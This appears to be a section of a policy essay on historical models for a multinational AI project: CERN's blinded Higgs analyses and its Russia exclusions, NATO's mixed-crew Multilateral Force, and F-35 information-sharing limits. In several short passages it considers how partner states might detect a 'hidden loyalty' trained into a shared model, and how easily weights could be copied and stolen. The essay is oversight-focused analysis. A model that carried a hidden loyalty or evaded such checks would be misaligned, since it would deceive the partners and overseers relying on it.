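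ATLAS had also been seeing an excess in its photon pairs, but neither collaboration knew exactly what the other had found. Gianotti and Incandela updated each other on their results almost daily but did not pass the news on to their teams. Apart from them, only Rolf Heuer, CERN's director-general, knew both sets of results. They said they stayed silent to keep the results confidential, stop the experiments influencing each other, and keep emotions out of the work. On 4 July, Gianotti and Incandela each presented a five-sigma signal.

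The agreement was convincing because the two teams were independent. They used different detectors and software, so a fault in one team's equipment or code was unlikely to appear in the other's. But experts from both experiments had met regularly to combine earlier results, and had agreed on common estimates of how often the collider should produce a Higgs boson. In 2012 the teams kept only their new results from each other, and only until both had finished.

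The wall between the two experiments also had nothing to do with nationality. Russian institutes had helped to build ATLAS, and the CMS detector contained brass from melted-down Soviet naval shells. A state with institutes in both experiments had people on each side of the wall. A French physicist on ATLAS could not see the results of a French physicist on CMS. No government could be shut out of a result simply because of which country it represented. The three people who knew both experiments' results were an Italian, an American and a German.

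A joint AI project could borrow the idea for its safety tests. Suppose states A, B and C want to know whether the new model has a hidden loyalty. They could form two test teams, each with staff from all three states and its own methods, and keep each team's results from the other until both had reported. If A's staff steered one team towards a clean result, the other team might still find the problem, and the disagreement would give B and C a reason to look again. If access were split by nationality and only A's citizens could see the tests, B and C would have no second result to compare.

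The arrangement would be harder to run in an AI project than it was at CERN. Two teams that used the same test questions would have the same blind spots, so the project would have to pay for two sets of tools. The partners would have to agree on who sees both results early, which matters more when that person could warn one government before the others. The Higgs boson result could wait three weeks, but a team that found a dangerous fault in a running model would need a way to report it at once. Gianotti and Incandela's evidence that people kept the secret is their own impression, from a community where a leak would have caused little more than embarrassment.

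### Russia, Belarus and the Dubna institute

CERN first used exclusion on a large scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Two weeks later the Council suspended Russia's observer status, and in spring 2023 the experiments stopped listing Russian institutes on their papers. In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. The agreements were due to end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023).

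The decision covered institutes, and CERN said that it would continue to work with Russian and Belarusian scientists who had other affiliations. Employers therefore mattered more than passports, and the rule had some odd results:

| Person | Position at CERN after November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Russian citizen employed by a Moscow institute | Excluded |
| French citizen employed by the same institute | Excluded |
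| Russian citizen employed by a German university | Can continue |
| Russian citizen employed by JINR, already on a CERN experiment | Can continue |
| Russian citizen newly hired by JINR | Cannot join |

Counts of the people affected differ. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today, but several hundred belonged to JINR and were exempt. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) gave CERN's figure of about 500 that September and reported that around 15 Belarusians had already been cut off. When the agreement ended, Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) put the number of Russians at about 350.

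Many of these people had lived near Geneva for years and would lose their visas along with their CERN positions. Colleagues helped them look for other employers, giving priority to those who could not safely go home and those needed for the machines. About 90 found jobs in Europe or the United States. Some had signed statements against the Russian government, and a rule based on citizenship would have expelled them along with the institutes they had left.

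The break with Russia cost CERN 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. ATLAS moved tasks and know-how from Russian institutes to others. Mnich told Physics Today that he felt this had worked in most cases, but that science might suffer in some. Russian physicists lost their part in the work but can still read the published results. A state expelled from a secret AI project would also lose access to the results and any chance to see what its former partners did next.

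JINR kept its place because it is an international organisation with its own agreement, although Russia dominates it. According to Hryn'ova, Russia provides over 80 per cent of its budget and Russian citizens make up 93 per cent of its staff. Gianotti (2024), by then director-general, reported in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the Council had decided that month not to end the agreement. It now runs until January 2030. A CERN spokesman defended the exception to Swissinfo on the grounds that JINR, like CERN, is internationally organised. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, had told The Times that the collaboration gave Russian spies a "backdoor" to the latest science.

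Some physicists wanted to keep the link. Hannes Jung, an emeritus physicist at the German laboratory DESY, valued it as a channel of communication. His colleague Sasha Glazov, who comes from Dubna, warned that young Russians shut out of CERN might go to China or use their skills for the Russian military.

The Council kept JINR on restricted terms. Mnich lists a ban on new projects and joint events and a freeze on contracts for new people from institutes in Russia. CERN and JINR scientists no longer sit on each other's scientific committees. These measures bring back nationality, or more exactly affiliation, as a condition of entry to CERN, but none of them closes data or meetings to a JINR physicist who already works on an experiment.

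This was still the case in 2026. According to slides from IN2P3 (2026), the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, 320 JINR scientists were working at CERN on 24 May. Ukraine had placed JINR under sanctions in August 2025, and Hryn'ova called on other governments to do the same. Physics World asked JINR about her claims for its article *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts*, and JINR's spokesman said that nobody from the administration could comment. The published summary of CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), held in June, lists no item on Russia or JINR.

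If Hryn'ova is right about JINR, how well an affiliation rule works depends on which institutions it lists. The rule can let a dissident keep access by changing jobs, but it also admits anyone whose employer still has an agreement with CERN. Because CERN has so little to keep secret, it does not vet people as a weapons laboratory would.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers often call for a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. A reply under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, written with an AI model, cites a survey by the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, that reportedly found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects using the label. Some were meant as a public counterweight to AI companies or a way to secure computing power for Europe. Others were meant as an international institute to test models or a joint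 project to build frontier ones.

When European politicians call for a CERN for AI, they mostly have money and computing in mind. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a research council to pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Commission later described its "AI gigafactories", a series of supercomputers, as akin to a CERN for AI. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint in Science|Business, argues that these schemes bear little resemblance to CERN. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a publicly controlled centre founded by treaty. Their case, summarised in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, rests on CERN's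 independence, stability and collaboration.

The proposals keep less of CERN's openness the closer they come to building the most capable models. Chatham House, the British policy institute, imagines a CERN-like body that coordinates AI safety research and gives researchers platforms for open communication. This is the closest to Article II of CERN's convention, but such openness suits safety findings better than model weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes €30–35 billion of spending on computing over three years and several levels of security, with openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary". Its staff would therefore have to separate open material from secret material, a task CERN's founders avoided. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* departs furthest from CERN's practice by proposing to merge frontier AI efforts into one highly secure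 project. He also wants the project to be transparent, but such a secure project could hardly publish everything it produces.

Even a fairly open European "CERN for AI" might restrict which countries can join. The EU already excludes non-members from projects in areas it considers strategic, such as cyber security. Swissinfo reported fears that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could be left out for the same reason.

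## The mixed-crew nuclear fleet that NATO planned in the 1960s

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a fleet of nuclear missile ships that several NATO members would own together. Each ship's crew would come from several countries, so that no government could take a ship or its missiles for its own use. The allies never built this Multilateral Force (MLF), but they negotiated over it for almost two years and tried out a mixed crew on an American destroyer. Unlike CERN, which had few secrets, the MLF would have put foreign sailors beside a weapon whose design they were not allowed to know.

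### Ships, missiles and nationalities

American officials were thinking mainly of West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons. They hoped that a share in a joint force would keep it from wanting its own. President Johnson wrote in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) that an agreement would "greatly reduce the danger of any separate nuclear adventure by the Germans".

The military case for the fleet was weaker. The U.S. State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*, sent in June 1962, gave Thomas Finletter, the American ambassador to NATO, a statement to read to the other members. In it, the United States said that its forces already covered the Soviet targets and that there was no urgent need for new medium-range missiles. If the allies wanted some anyway, the United States would join a force at sea that the members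 owned, financed, controlled and manned together, but it would consider no other arrangement.

The Americans wanted to start with no more than about 200 missiles. By April 1964 a military working group had arrived at a plan for 25 surface ships with eight missiles each, according to the Wilson Center's *Briefing by Permanent Representative to NATO, 'Multilateral Force Project'* (1964), an Italian diplomat's report to his defence minister. The ships would carry the Polaris A-3, a missile built for American submarines, and patrol parts of the Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

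The 1962 instructions required a mix of nationalities on every ship and among the people who handled its missiles. Three nationalities would be enough, provided that none was "predominant", but the instructions set no percentage for the largest share. The 40 per cent ceiling that appears in accounts of the trial ship was a rule for that ship's departments.

Mixed crews would have made it hard for any one government to withdraw an MLF ship, because it would have had to persuade a crew that mostly answered to other governments. Washington was also proposing that British bombers and American submarines serve under NATO's supreme commander with their own national crews. According to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals*, a March 1963 press report on Papers Past, either country could take these back whenever it judged that its supreme national interests required it.

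### Sailing, arming and firing

To sail a Multilateral Force ship home against the others' wishes, one nation's sailors would have needed to control the bridge and the engine room at the same time. If they made up a third of the crew and were spread across the departments, they would have been outnumbered in each, and anyone they failed to lock up could have raised the alarm by radio. Mixed crews offered less protection against two nations acting together, because even with each nation limited to 40 per cent, two could supply 80 per cent of a department.

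A stolen ship might also have been hard to find. In February 1963 hijackers took a Venezuelan freighter, the Anzoátegui, and the US Navy had trouble tracking it. President Kennedy remarked that month that surface missile ships would be hard to track too, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He was discussing how to present the plan to the Europeans, for whom this was an advantage because the Soviet Union could not sink a ship it could not find. The partners would have had the same difficulty finding a ship that one of them had seized.

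In NATO, American custodians usually guarded the warheads meant for allied forces. Kennedy's advisers wanted to drop this practice in the Multilateral Force, because they thought allies would find the force more attractive if the United States exercised its control at the top, as the other members would, "rather than all the way along the line". The mixed crew would then have had to guard the warheads itself, without a separate American guard. Kennedy learned only at this meeting that the plan would require Congress to change the law on custody. He seems to have accepted that, on the understanding that no missile could be fired without unanimous agreement.

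A lock could have done some of the custodians' work. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The allies were still discussing locks in December 1964, when Harold Wilson, the new British prime minister, visited Washington. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) for 9 December records that Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, asked whether the American veto should be physical as well as legal. A legal veto works only if the people aboard obey it, while a lock would still work if they did not. Someone left alone with a warhead for long enough might find a way round the lock, but a mixed crew would have made that harder.

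The last step, firing, needed political consent. Kennedy's negotiators defended a rule of unanimity among the participating governments. Healey foresaw at least three vetoes, one each for the United States and Britain as suppliers of the weapons and one shared by the non-nuclear members. He thought the Germans might need their own veto for the sake of equality.

Each added veto made misuse less likely but also made the force less frightening to the Soviet Union. Italy argued that nobody would believe in a deterrent that needed unanimous consent, and proposed that a small committee decide for everyone. (Threshold sharing, a similar method now used for digital secrets, splits a key so that a set number of holders must combine their parts to use it.) The smaller allies, who would have had no seat on the committee, objected. The United States did not want to lose them, so it did not support Italy's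 proposal.

The partners also disagreed about how long the American veto would last. Johnson held that the charter must require American consent to fire, but that the members could reconsider if Europe united under a single political authority. Any revision would need every member's approval. The British feared that this would encourage Germans who hoped for a European force free of Washington, and Wilson wanted the words "now and forever" in the agreement. Healey also asked how the members would recover the force if NATO collapsed. This problem would be harder for a joint AI project, because partners who divided up the model's weights could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

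### What allied sailors would not learn

The Atomic Energy Act, which had cut Britain off in 1946, still kept the design of American warheads from most allies. Congress had relaxed it in 1958 for countries that had already made substantial progress on their own nuclear weapons, but in practice only Britain benefited. The United States could train German or Italian sailors to use a nuclear weapon but not to build one. The change that Kennedy's advisers discussed concerned who held the warheads, not who knew how they worked.

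Mixed crews would therefore have let partners monitor a weapon's use without access to its design. A Dutch sailor could have noticed that his ship had left its patrol area or that the missile crew was preparing a launch nobody had ordered. He could not have told whether the warheads would explode, or whether the Americans had built in a way to disable them.

American officials protected their secrets by law and also by limiting which weapons could have mixed crews, because people who work on a machine every day learn a good deal about it. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964) records a meeting on 7 December at which American and British officials discussed mixed crews for Minuteman, the long-range missile based in the United States. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, objected that the United States was redesigning the missile and that having foreigners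 in the crews would make this difficult to hide from the Soviet Union. Two days later he called mixed manning of Minuteman impossible. The British accepted that mixed crews would have to be limited to the fleet and to bombers, which Healey conceded were obsolescent.

The same concern affected the choice of ships. Submarines would have been harder for an enemy to find, but American officials had worried that allied crews would learn about the submarines' nuclear reactors. John McCone, the director of the CIA, doubted that the risk was significant, and Kennedy asked for a review. Meanwhile, his negotiators defended surface ships on other grounds, such as their cost and how much sooner they would be ready.

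Healey argued that nationally operated forces would not spread nuclear weapons but mixed crews might, since non-nuclear countries would supply some of the people operating the weapons. The Americans stressed this risk less. Working beside Americans every day would have let a German sailor watch them, but it would also have taught him how a nuclear force runs.

A joint AI project could divide access along the same line. Staff from every partner might monitor the chips, the users and the guarded servers that hold the weights, while only one state had access to the training code. The shared staff would notice an unapproved training run or unusual use, but they would probably miss a hidden loyalty in the model, just as a sailor would have missed a secret switch inside a warhead. Theft is also easier to hide in an AI project. A sailor stealing a Polaris missile would have had to move about 16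 tons past his shipmates, whereas a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

### The trial on the Claude V. Ricketts

In July 1963 Kennedy asked for a study of an experimental mixed-manned ship in the American Sixth Fleet. He wanted to test whether mixed manning worked and to show that the United States was still interested in the Multilateral Force, or MLF (Bundy, 1963, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*). By January 1964 West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain had agreed to take part (Rusk, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson*). The Dutch were undecided and later joined, but the Belgians declined.

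The US Navy provided a guided-missile destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, and ran the trial from June 1964 to the end of 1965. The fullest account is a 2006 magazine article, The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*. The Americans supplied 10 officers and 164 sailors, about half the crew, and the six allies supplied the rest. Everyone worked in English. The allied sailors trained at home and in American naval schools, then spent several weeks alongside the Americans they were replacing.

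The crew mixed thoroughly. On a typical bridge watch an Italian officer was in charge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. Men slept with the division they worked in, and Stars and Stripes (1964), the American military newspaper, reported that this sometimes put men from seven nations in one compartment. The allies' own navies still set their pay, and because American warships did not allow alcohol, the men got a few extra cents a day to replace the drink they would have had at home. When a sailor broke the rules, the captain dealt with him together with the senior officer aboard from the man's own country.

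Accounts of the crew's balance do not quite agree. No nation was supposed to supply more than 40 per cent of any department, yet Americans reportedly made up half the crew. Either the rule covered only some departments or only the allies, or the trial did not meet it.

Participants judged the trial a success. The ship's captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, returned from five months in the Mediterranean in July 1965 more convinced that mixed manning was militarily feasible, the N.Z. Press Association's *Mixed-Manning “Feasible”* reported. Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, concluded that men of different nations could handle a complex ship "smoothly and effectively". Both had reason to say so, since they worked for the government promoting the plan. *In Common Cause* (2005), a history in the Journal of Military History, also calls the demonstration a considerable success, but finds that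 mixed manning had inherent long-term disadvantages.

The trial tested whether a mixed crew could run a ship, but not whether the crew could stop one of its members' governments from taking it. The Ricketts carried no Polaris missiles, and it remained an American ship with an American captain and second-in-command. No one tried to seize it, and the accounts include no exercise in which one nation's sailors pretended to. Such an exercise might have shown how quickly the other sailors noticed and whether they resisted or waited for orders from home.

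The result still has some value for mutual monitoring, because sailors who could not follow one another's work would monitor it poorly. The Ricketts gave some evidence that people from seven countries could learn a common routine well enough to notice when something was out of place.

### Why the allies dropped the plan

The Soviet Union objected that the MLF would put a German finger on the nuclear trigger. Wilson told Johnson that he had answered this in Moscow, before taking office, by saying the plan would put German fingers on the safety catch. He was right if launches required unanimity, because West Germany could then have blocked a launch but not ordered one. The Soviet fear made more sense if the American veto might one day lapse, which also worried the British.

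France was building its own nuclear force and wanted no part in one that Washington could veto. The Americans were anxious not to worsen this disagreement. George Ball, the under secretary of state and one of the plan's main supporters, warned that a promise never to give up the veto would help the followers of Charles de Gaulle, the French president.

British critics mocked the mixed crews. Time reported that Field Marshal Montgomery, the wartime commander, had called the idea "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords and asked how a ship could fight with a crew that was part Portuguese, part Belgian and part Danish. Lord Jellicoe, speaking for the British government (Hansard, 1964), accepted that a mixed-manned force could be made to work but said the question was whether it was necessary. The Italian diplomat thought Britain was trying to stop the MLF, or at least to make it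 look like an ordinary NATO force.

The Wilson Center's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964) sets out the rival plan that Harold Wilson's government then offered. Britain would contribute submarines and bombers and share control over them, but it resisted joining the mixed-manned fleet. Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, argued that equality among the partners depended on control rather than manning. Ball replied that the Germans would again have a lesser position if Britain stayed out of the mixed crews.

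The plan's strongest supporters were in the State Department, while Pentagon officials were sceptical, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. Kennedy had also worried in 1963 that the project might fail and discredit the United States.

On 17 December 1964, a week after Wilson's visit, Johnson ordered that no American official should press for a binding agreement. He wanted the Europeans to agree among themselves, but without American pressure they did not. By February 1965 West Germany, with an election approaching, seemed content to shelve the question, according to an American paper held by the National Security Archive (1965). Much of the crew trial on the Ricketts therefore took place when no government was still pushing to build the fleet.

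Healey had argued during the December talks that handling missiles would teach the allies little about nuclear strategy, and that they needed to work through the hard problems of planning. NATO eventually moved in that direction. In April 1966, in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345*, Johnson asked for ways to involve the main allies more closely in nuclear planning, with or without a joint force. At the end of that year NATO created its Nuclear Planning Group, where West Germany's defence minister could discuss how the alliance would use nuclear weapons. The American warheads on German soil stayed in American custody.

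## Alliance secrecy rules and the F-35 programme

NATO members share secret plans and intelligence every day. Under their common rules, a citizen of any member state can read this material if they have the right clearance and a reason to see it, but each government decides what to share. The F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries, is a harder test of alliance secrecy because the partners build and fly the same complicated aircraft, which takes more than exchanging documents.

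### How a document reaches the next desk

NATO's directive on personnel security requires anyone reading material classified NATO Confidential or above to have a clearance at the right level, a need-to-know and a briefing on how to protect it. Members follow an agreed standard for clearances, but each person's own government does the vetting, so the Netherlands relies on Turkey's vetting of Turkish officers, and vice versa. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* warns American staff that neither a senior post nor a high clearance gives access by itself.

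Suppose an American captain and a Dutch major work at the same NATO headquarters, both cleared for secret material. The captain writes an assessment of a Russian radar using two American reports. One is marked REL TO USA, NLD, which permits release to the Netherlands. The other is marked NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. American authors mark each paragraph separately, and the whole document takes the strictest of those markings. Her assessment is therefore NOFORN, and she can't show it to the major.

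She can ask the agency that wrote the second report to allow its release. Under a principle called originator control, whoever produced a piece of information keeps a say over where it goes next, however many people have handled it since. If the agency refuses, she can cut the paragraphs that draw on its report and release the rest to NATO. The major may then read the assessment if his work requires it, though he may not be able to tell that she cut anything. To show it to an Australian liaison officer in the same room, he needs the originator's approval, which he must get through a NATO committee because Australia is not a NATO member.

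| Label on the document | Dutch major | Australian liaison officer |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | No | No |
| REL TO USA, NLD | Yes, if his work requires it | No |
| REL TO USA, AUS, GBR | No | Yes, if his work requires it |
| NATO Secret | Yes, if his work requires it | Only with the originator's approval |
| NATO Secret, ATOMAL | Yes, after a further briefing | No |

ATOMAL is the label for nuclear information that the United States or Britain has released to NATO. It covers what allies need for planning and training, but not the warhead designs that American law kept from the sailors of the planned NATO fleet. ATOMAL information has its own briefing and registries.

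These rules suit allies who face a common enemy and mainly worry about leaks. They help much less when one ally suspects another. The Dutch major can check the captain's reasoning about the radar but not what she left out, and the rules give him no right to ask about it.

### What British staff could not see

The F-35 programme has had staff of mixed nationality from early on, though the United States dominates it. Britain joined in 1995 and paid £144 million, a tenth of the cost of the concept phase. By promising another $2 billion in 2001, Britain became the only top-rank partner, with 25 per cent of the votes on design and development, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The Joint Program Office in Washington, which runs the programme, has about 2,000 staff. In 2025, 38 of them were British, more than any other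 partner had sent. The United States pays 81.9 per cent of the shared costs and Britain 4.6 per cent, the next largest share.

Some of these British staff do jobs that Americans would otherwise do. Moore, Ito and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, put the number at about 35, spread across the programme office, the main contractor Lockheed Martin and a test site. An official told them that Britain had got clearances for these people without trouble and generally got the data it needed to make decisions.

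The same study, by a team at Cranfield University, collected the views of nine people from British companies and seven from government and Parliament. They described a good deal that British participants could not see:

- At some meetings, non-US citizens had to leave at certain points. One British firm was left with a single employee in the room, who happened to be American.
- A team designing a key component could not get data on operating temperatures and margins, so it could not make the part as efficient as possible.
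- An American company modified a part that went inside a British product, and the British firm was not allowed to know how. It designed around the part and sent the whole system to the United States for testing.
- Some approvals came with "U.S. eyes only" conditions on an item that the British firm was itself working on.
- According to James Arbuthnot, who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, the Americans changed the size of the aircraft's bomb bays without telling Britain.

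People who have to leave a meeting know that something is being withheld from them, and the firm with the modified part knew where the gap in its knowledge was. The bomb bays are more troubling for mutual monitoring, because Britain had staff in the programme and votes on the design, yet the people who changed the aircraft's shape did not tell Britain.

The evidence has limits. All the interviewees except Arbuthnot spoke anonymously, and companies could check their employees' comments for sensitive information before publication. Several interviewees said they could not always tell security restrictions from ordinary commercial rivalry. One firm lost software work on security grounds but never got a clear explanation from the American company or the US government, and suspected the real reason was commercial.

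Company staff also complained much more than officials. When interviewees rated, on a scale of one to ten, whether American rules had stopped them getting necessary technical data, company staff gave an average of 8.2 and officials 5.0. This is probably partly because officials dealt with the programme office directly, while British firms usually had to send their requests to Washington through an American company, which had little reason to press hard for them.

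### The dispute over software

British ministers wanted to use, repair and upgrade the F-35 without asking Washington, a freedom they called operational sovereignty. Much of the argument was about source code, the instructions that programmers write and can change. Without the code, Britain might have to rely on the United States whenever it wanted to fit a new missile or correct a fault.

On 14 March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, took the complaint to Congress and warned that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the threat stemmed from a fear that an aircraft with software under American control could be "switched off" without warning. Australian officials delivered a similar ultimatum, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*.

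Britain had more to bargain with than in 1942. It planned to buy up to 150 aircraft, according to the American notice published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, and it wanted the same short take-off version as the US Marine Corps. One official told Moore and colleagues that the US was also keen for Britain to sign the next agreement because that would attract other countries.

On 26 May, President Bush and British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the F-35 with its operational sovereignty intact. They also promised to protect sensitive technologies. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the two governments were still working out the details. DefenceTalk's *US reluctance to share technical knowledge threatens Joint Strike Fighter program* reports that the House of Commons Defence Committee, not satisfied with a general promise,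 urged the British government not to sign unless, by the end of the year, Washington had undertaken to disclose all the technical information Britain needed.

FlightGlobal reported that Drayson signed on 12 December and said he had received the necessary assurances. It also reported that week that the Ministry of Defence defined operational sovereignty as control over the essential aspects of the aircraft, so that Britain could operate it throughout its life at times of its own choosing.

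Britain's requirements went into an annex between the British and US governments, attached to the agreement that all the partners signed. British officials had spent three years working with the US government, Lockheed Martin and British firms on a list of more than 500 detailed requirements. An official told Moore and colleagues that the annex was morally, if not legally, binding, and that Britain brought it up when it needed to settle a dispute.

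The settlement concerned what Britain would be able to do with the aircraft, and did not give it a general right to read the software. In 2009 the programme office announced that it would not release the source code. The people interviewed in 2011 disagreed about how much this mattered. One company said it had received the code it needed, though not all the code it wanted. Another had never had access to the software and expected to struggle to understand failures. One official thought Britain would not get everything it needed, even though some of the commitments were in writing.

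### What partners can check today

By 2025 Britain had most of the facilities it wanted for independent use, though several of them still depended on the United States.

| What Britain wants to do | What it controls | What it still lacks or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the aircraft what threats to expect | Writes its own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise threats | The laboratory is on a US air base in Florida, shared with Australia and Canada |
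| Find out whether the aircraft works as promised | Runs its own tests, some of them by an RAF squadron in California | Upgrades come from the joint programme, late |
| Check that the aircraft is still hard to detect | Can repair the stealth coating at its own base | Its measuring facility will not open until the 2030s |
| Keep the aircraft flying | Has its own maintenance hangar and packs of spares for deployments | The US government owns the spares pool and the maintenance software |
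| Fit British and European missiles | Develops or buys the missiles | The programme office provides the laboratories and test aircraft |

Other partners can do less with the software. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told a House of Lords inquiry that Britain and Australia form a second tier below the United States (International Relations and Defence Committee, *The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025). Italy, the Netherlands and Norway have their own reprogramming laboratory but cannot modify the software as much. Italian and British officers who fly the same aircraft have different rights over its software because their governments made different agreements.

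The ranking can also change. Bronk told the committee that Australia was competing with Britain to be the favoured partner. Australia had 72 aircraft to Britain's 37 and flew them nearly twice as much. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and Turkish pilots and programme staff had to leave.

Drayson's old worry came up at the same hearing. Bronk said that, as far as he could gather, the F-35 has no hidden switch that would disable it immediately. He reasoned that such a switch would put the Americans' own aircraft in enormous danger if an enemy found it. But he thought the United States could in theory cut off access to the maintenance software, which would make it very difficult for Britain to keep its fleet flying in the medium term.

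His argument about the hidden switch depends on American self-interest, and it holds only for a fault that would endanger both owners. A joint AI project could not rely on it in the same way, because if A trained a hidden loyalty to itself into the shared model, A's own copies might work just as well.

British staff in the programme office give their government some further insight into what the Americans are doing, but it is hard to judge how much. The National Audit Office heard that these staff had built close and productive relationships over many years. It could not fully assess their influence because the ministry's team in the programme office does not formally report on its activities. Sophy Antrobus, of King's College London, called the embedded staff Britain's best route for influence. She added that even the US government struggled to hold the programme to account, with every aircraft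 delivered in 2024 arriving late, by an average of 238 days.

Britain has also neglected a check that was entirely under its own control. Its planned facility for measuring stealth would let it confirm that wear has not made its aircraft easier to detect. In 2021 the ministry halted construction for three years to save £82 million, although the National Audit Office calculated that the delay would eventually add £16 million to the cost. Partners in a joint AI project could likewise fight hard for the right to build an expensive test laboratory and then delay it to save money.

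### What the restrictions cost

Moore and colleagues' interviewees usually estimated that Washington took six to nine months to process an F-35 approval request. Because of this delay, one British company decided after a fire at a supplier's factory that it would be better to wait for the supplier to rebuild than to seek American approval for another. Other firms kept to safe designs because a new idea meant a new request. Two interviewees could not name any technology that the rules had kept off the aircraft. A third said a British firm had proposed one that Lockheed Martin could not get Washington to approve. The firm took less valuable work instead, though the interviewee did not think the result was clearly bad for the aircraft.

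The restrictions also made European partners reluctant to share information about two missiles they wanted to fit to the F-35, Meteor and ASRAAM. Some firms began designing products without American parts to avoid American export rules. Arbuthnot, though no opponent of the alliance, openly encouraged British industry to do this.

Secrecy is not necessarily the cause of every delay. The Meteor missile is late, and the ministry does not expect it in full service before the early 2030s. In 2011 an official predicted that the United States would refuse the missile's makers the software they needed to fit it to the F-35. But the National Audit Office attributes the delay to the programme office, which gave the missile low priority and too few opportunities for this work, and does not mention withheld code.

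In Afghanistan, national secrecy hampered allies fighting side by side. Countries in the NATO-led force brought their own secret computer networks. American units did much of their planning on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, which most allies could not use. To share a report with a neighbouring unit from another country, officers often had to have it cleared for release and then move it by hand between systems.

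In 2010 the coalition joined its members' national systems together in the Afghan Mission Network. NATO ran a common core, and countries connected their own extensions to it. American commanders moved the daily running of the war from SIPRNet to the shared network, keeping SIPRNet for what they would not share. This made sharing the default, whereas on SIPRNet an American officer had to take an extra step to share a report with the British. NATO later based a standing programme, Federated Mission Networking, on the experience, so that future coalitions would not have to build their network in the middle of a war.

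A joint AI project could copy the order of work. If its engineers wrote code and recorded test results on a common system from the start, A would have to remove whatever it wanted to keep to itself, and B and C might notice. If they began on A's national system, B and C would see only what A's officials had found time to release.

### Passports and substantive contacts

The F-35 programme also made British workplaces subject to the US arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which take account of every citizenship a person has held. One firm in the Cranfield study employed people of 53 nationalities. British law barred it from asking job applicants for their nationality, while its American approvals required it to list the nationalities of its staff. Another firm moved employees from certain countries to other projects because it assumed that the US government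 would refuse them.

A new section of the rules, 126.18, came into force in August 2011, three months after the study appeared. It applies to foreign companies and governments already permitted to hold unclassified American defence articles or data. They may give access to regular employees who are dual or third-country nationals, without asking the US government about each person, if they guard against the material being passed on.

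Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written after the June 2026 order that cut foreign staff off from two AI models, summarises the test for access. Nationality alone does not prohibit access. The employer can either rely on a clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

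A British firm might employ two engineers who each hold British and Iranian passports. One left Iran as a child and has no remaining links there, while the other goes back every summer and owns a share in a Tehran business. A passport rule would treat them alike, but under the contacts test the firm could admit the first and would have good reason to refuse the second. The contacts test takes more work, since someone has to ask personal questions and judge the answers, and it could weigh unfairly on people with large families abroad. Both tests would miss a British-born engineer with no visible foreign ties who sold secrets for money.

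The AUKUS rules of 2024 went further for two countries. Approved companies and agencies in Australia, Britain and the United States may now exchange a wide range of arms and technical data without a licence for each transfer, although some listed technologies still follow the old procedure. British and Australian citizens with a second nationality may receive classified articles if they hold a clearance. An earlier attempt to ease transfers, the defence trade treaty ratified in 2010, came with about six pages of excluded items, including many for the F-35, and one official told Moore and colleagues that Britain felt insulted.

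AUKUS makes a person's nationality matter less, but their country's place in the alliance matters as much as before. A Dutch company that makes F-35 parts gains nothing from AUKUS, however carefully it vets its staff, because the Netherlands is not a member.

### The case for limits

Defenders of these rules argue that allies would share less without them. If a government could not restrict where Britain sent its secrets, it would have to trust every later reader, and the safest course would be to share with nobody. REL TO markings and originator control let it share a secret with Britain without also sharing it with everyone Britain works with.

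The F-35 gives this argument some support. The United States has let Britain and Australia change more of the aircraft's software than Italy, the Netherlands or Norway. If it had had to treat all the partners alike, it might well have given them all the lower level of access. The British complaints also support the argument. According to Moore and colleagues, some firms hesitated to bring their own technology to American projects because they feared that the US government would pass it to their American competitors. They were withholding information because there was no reliable limit on its release.

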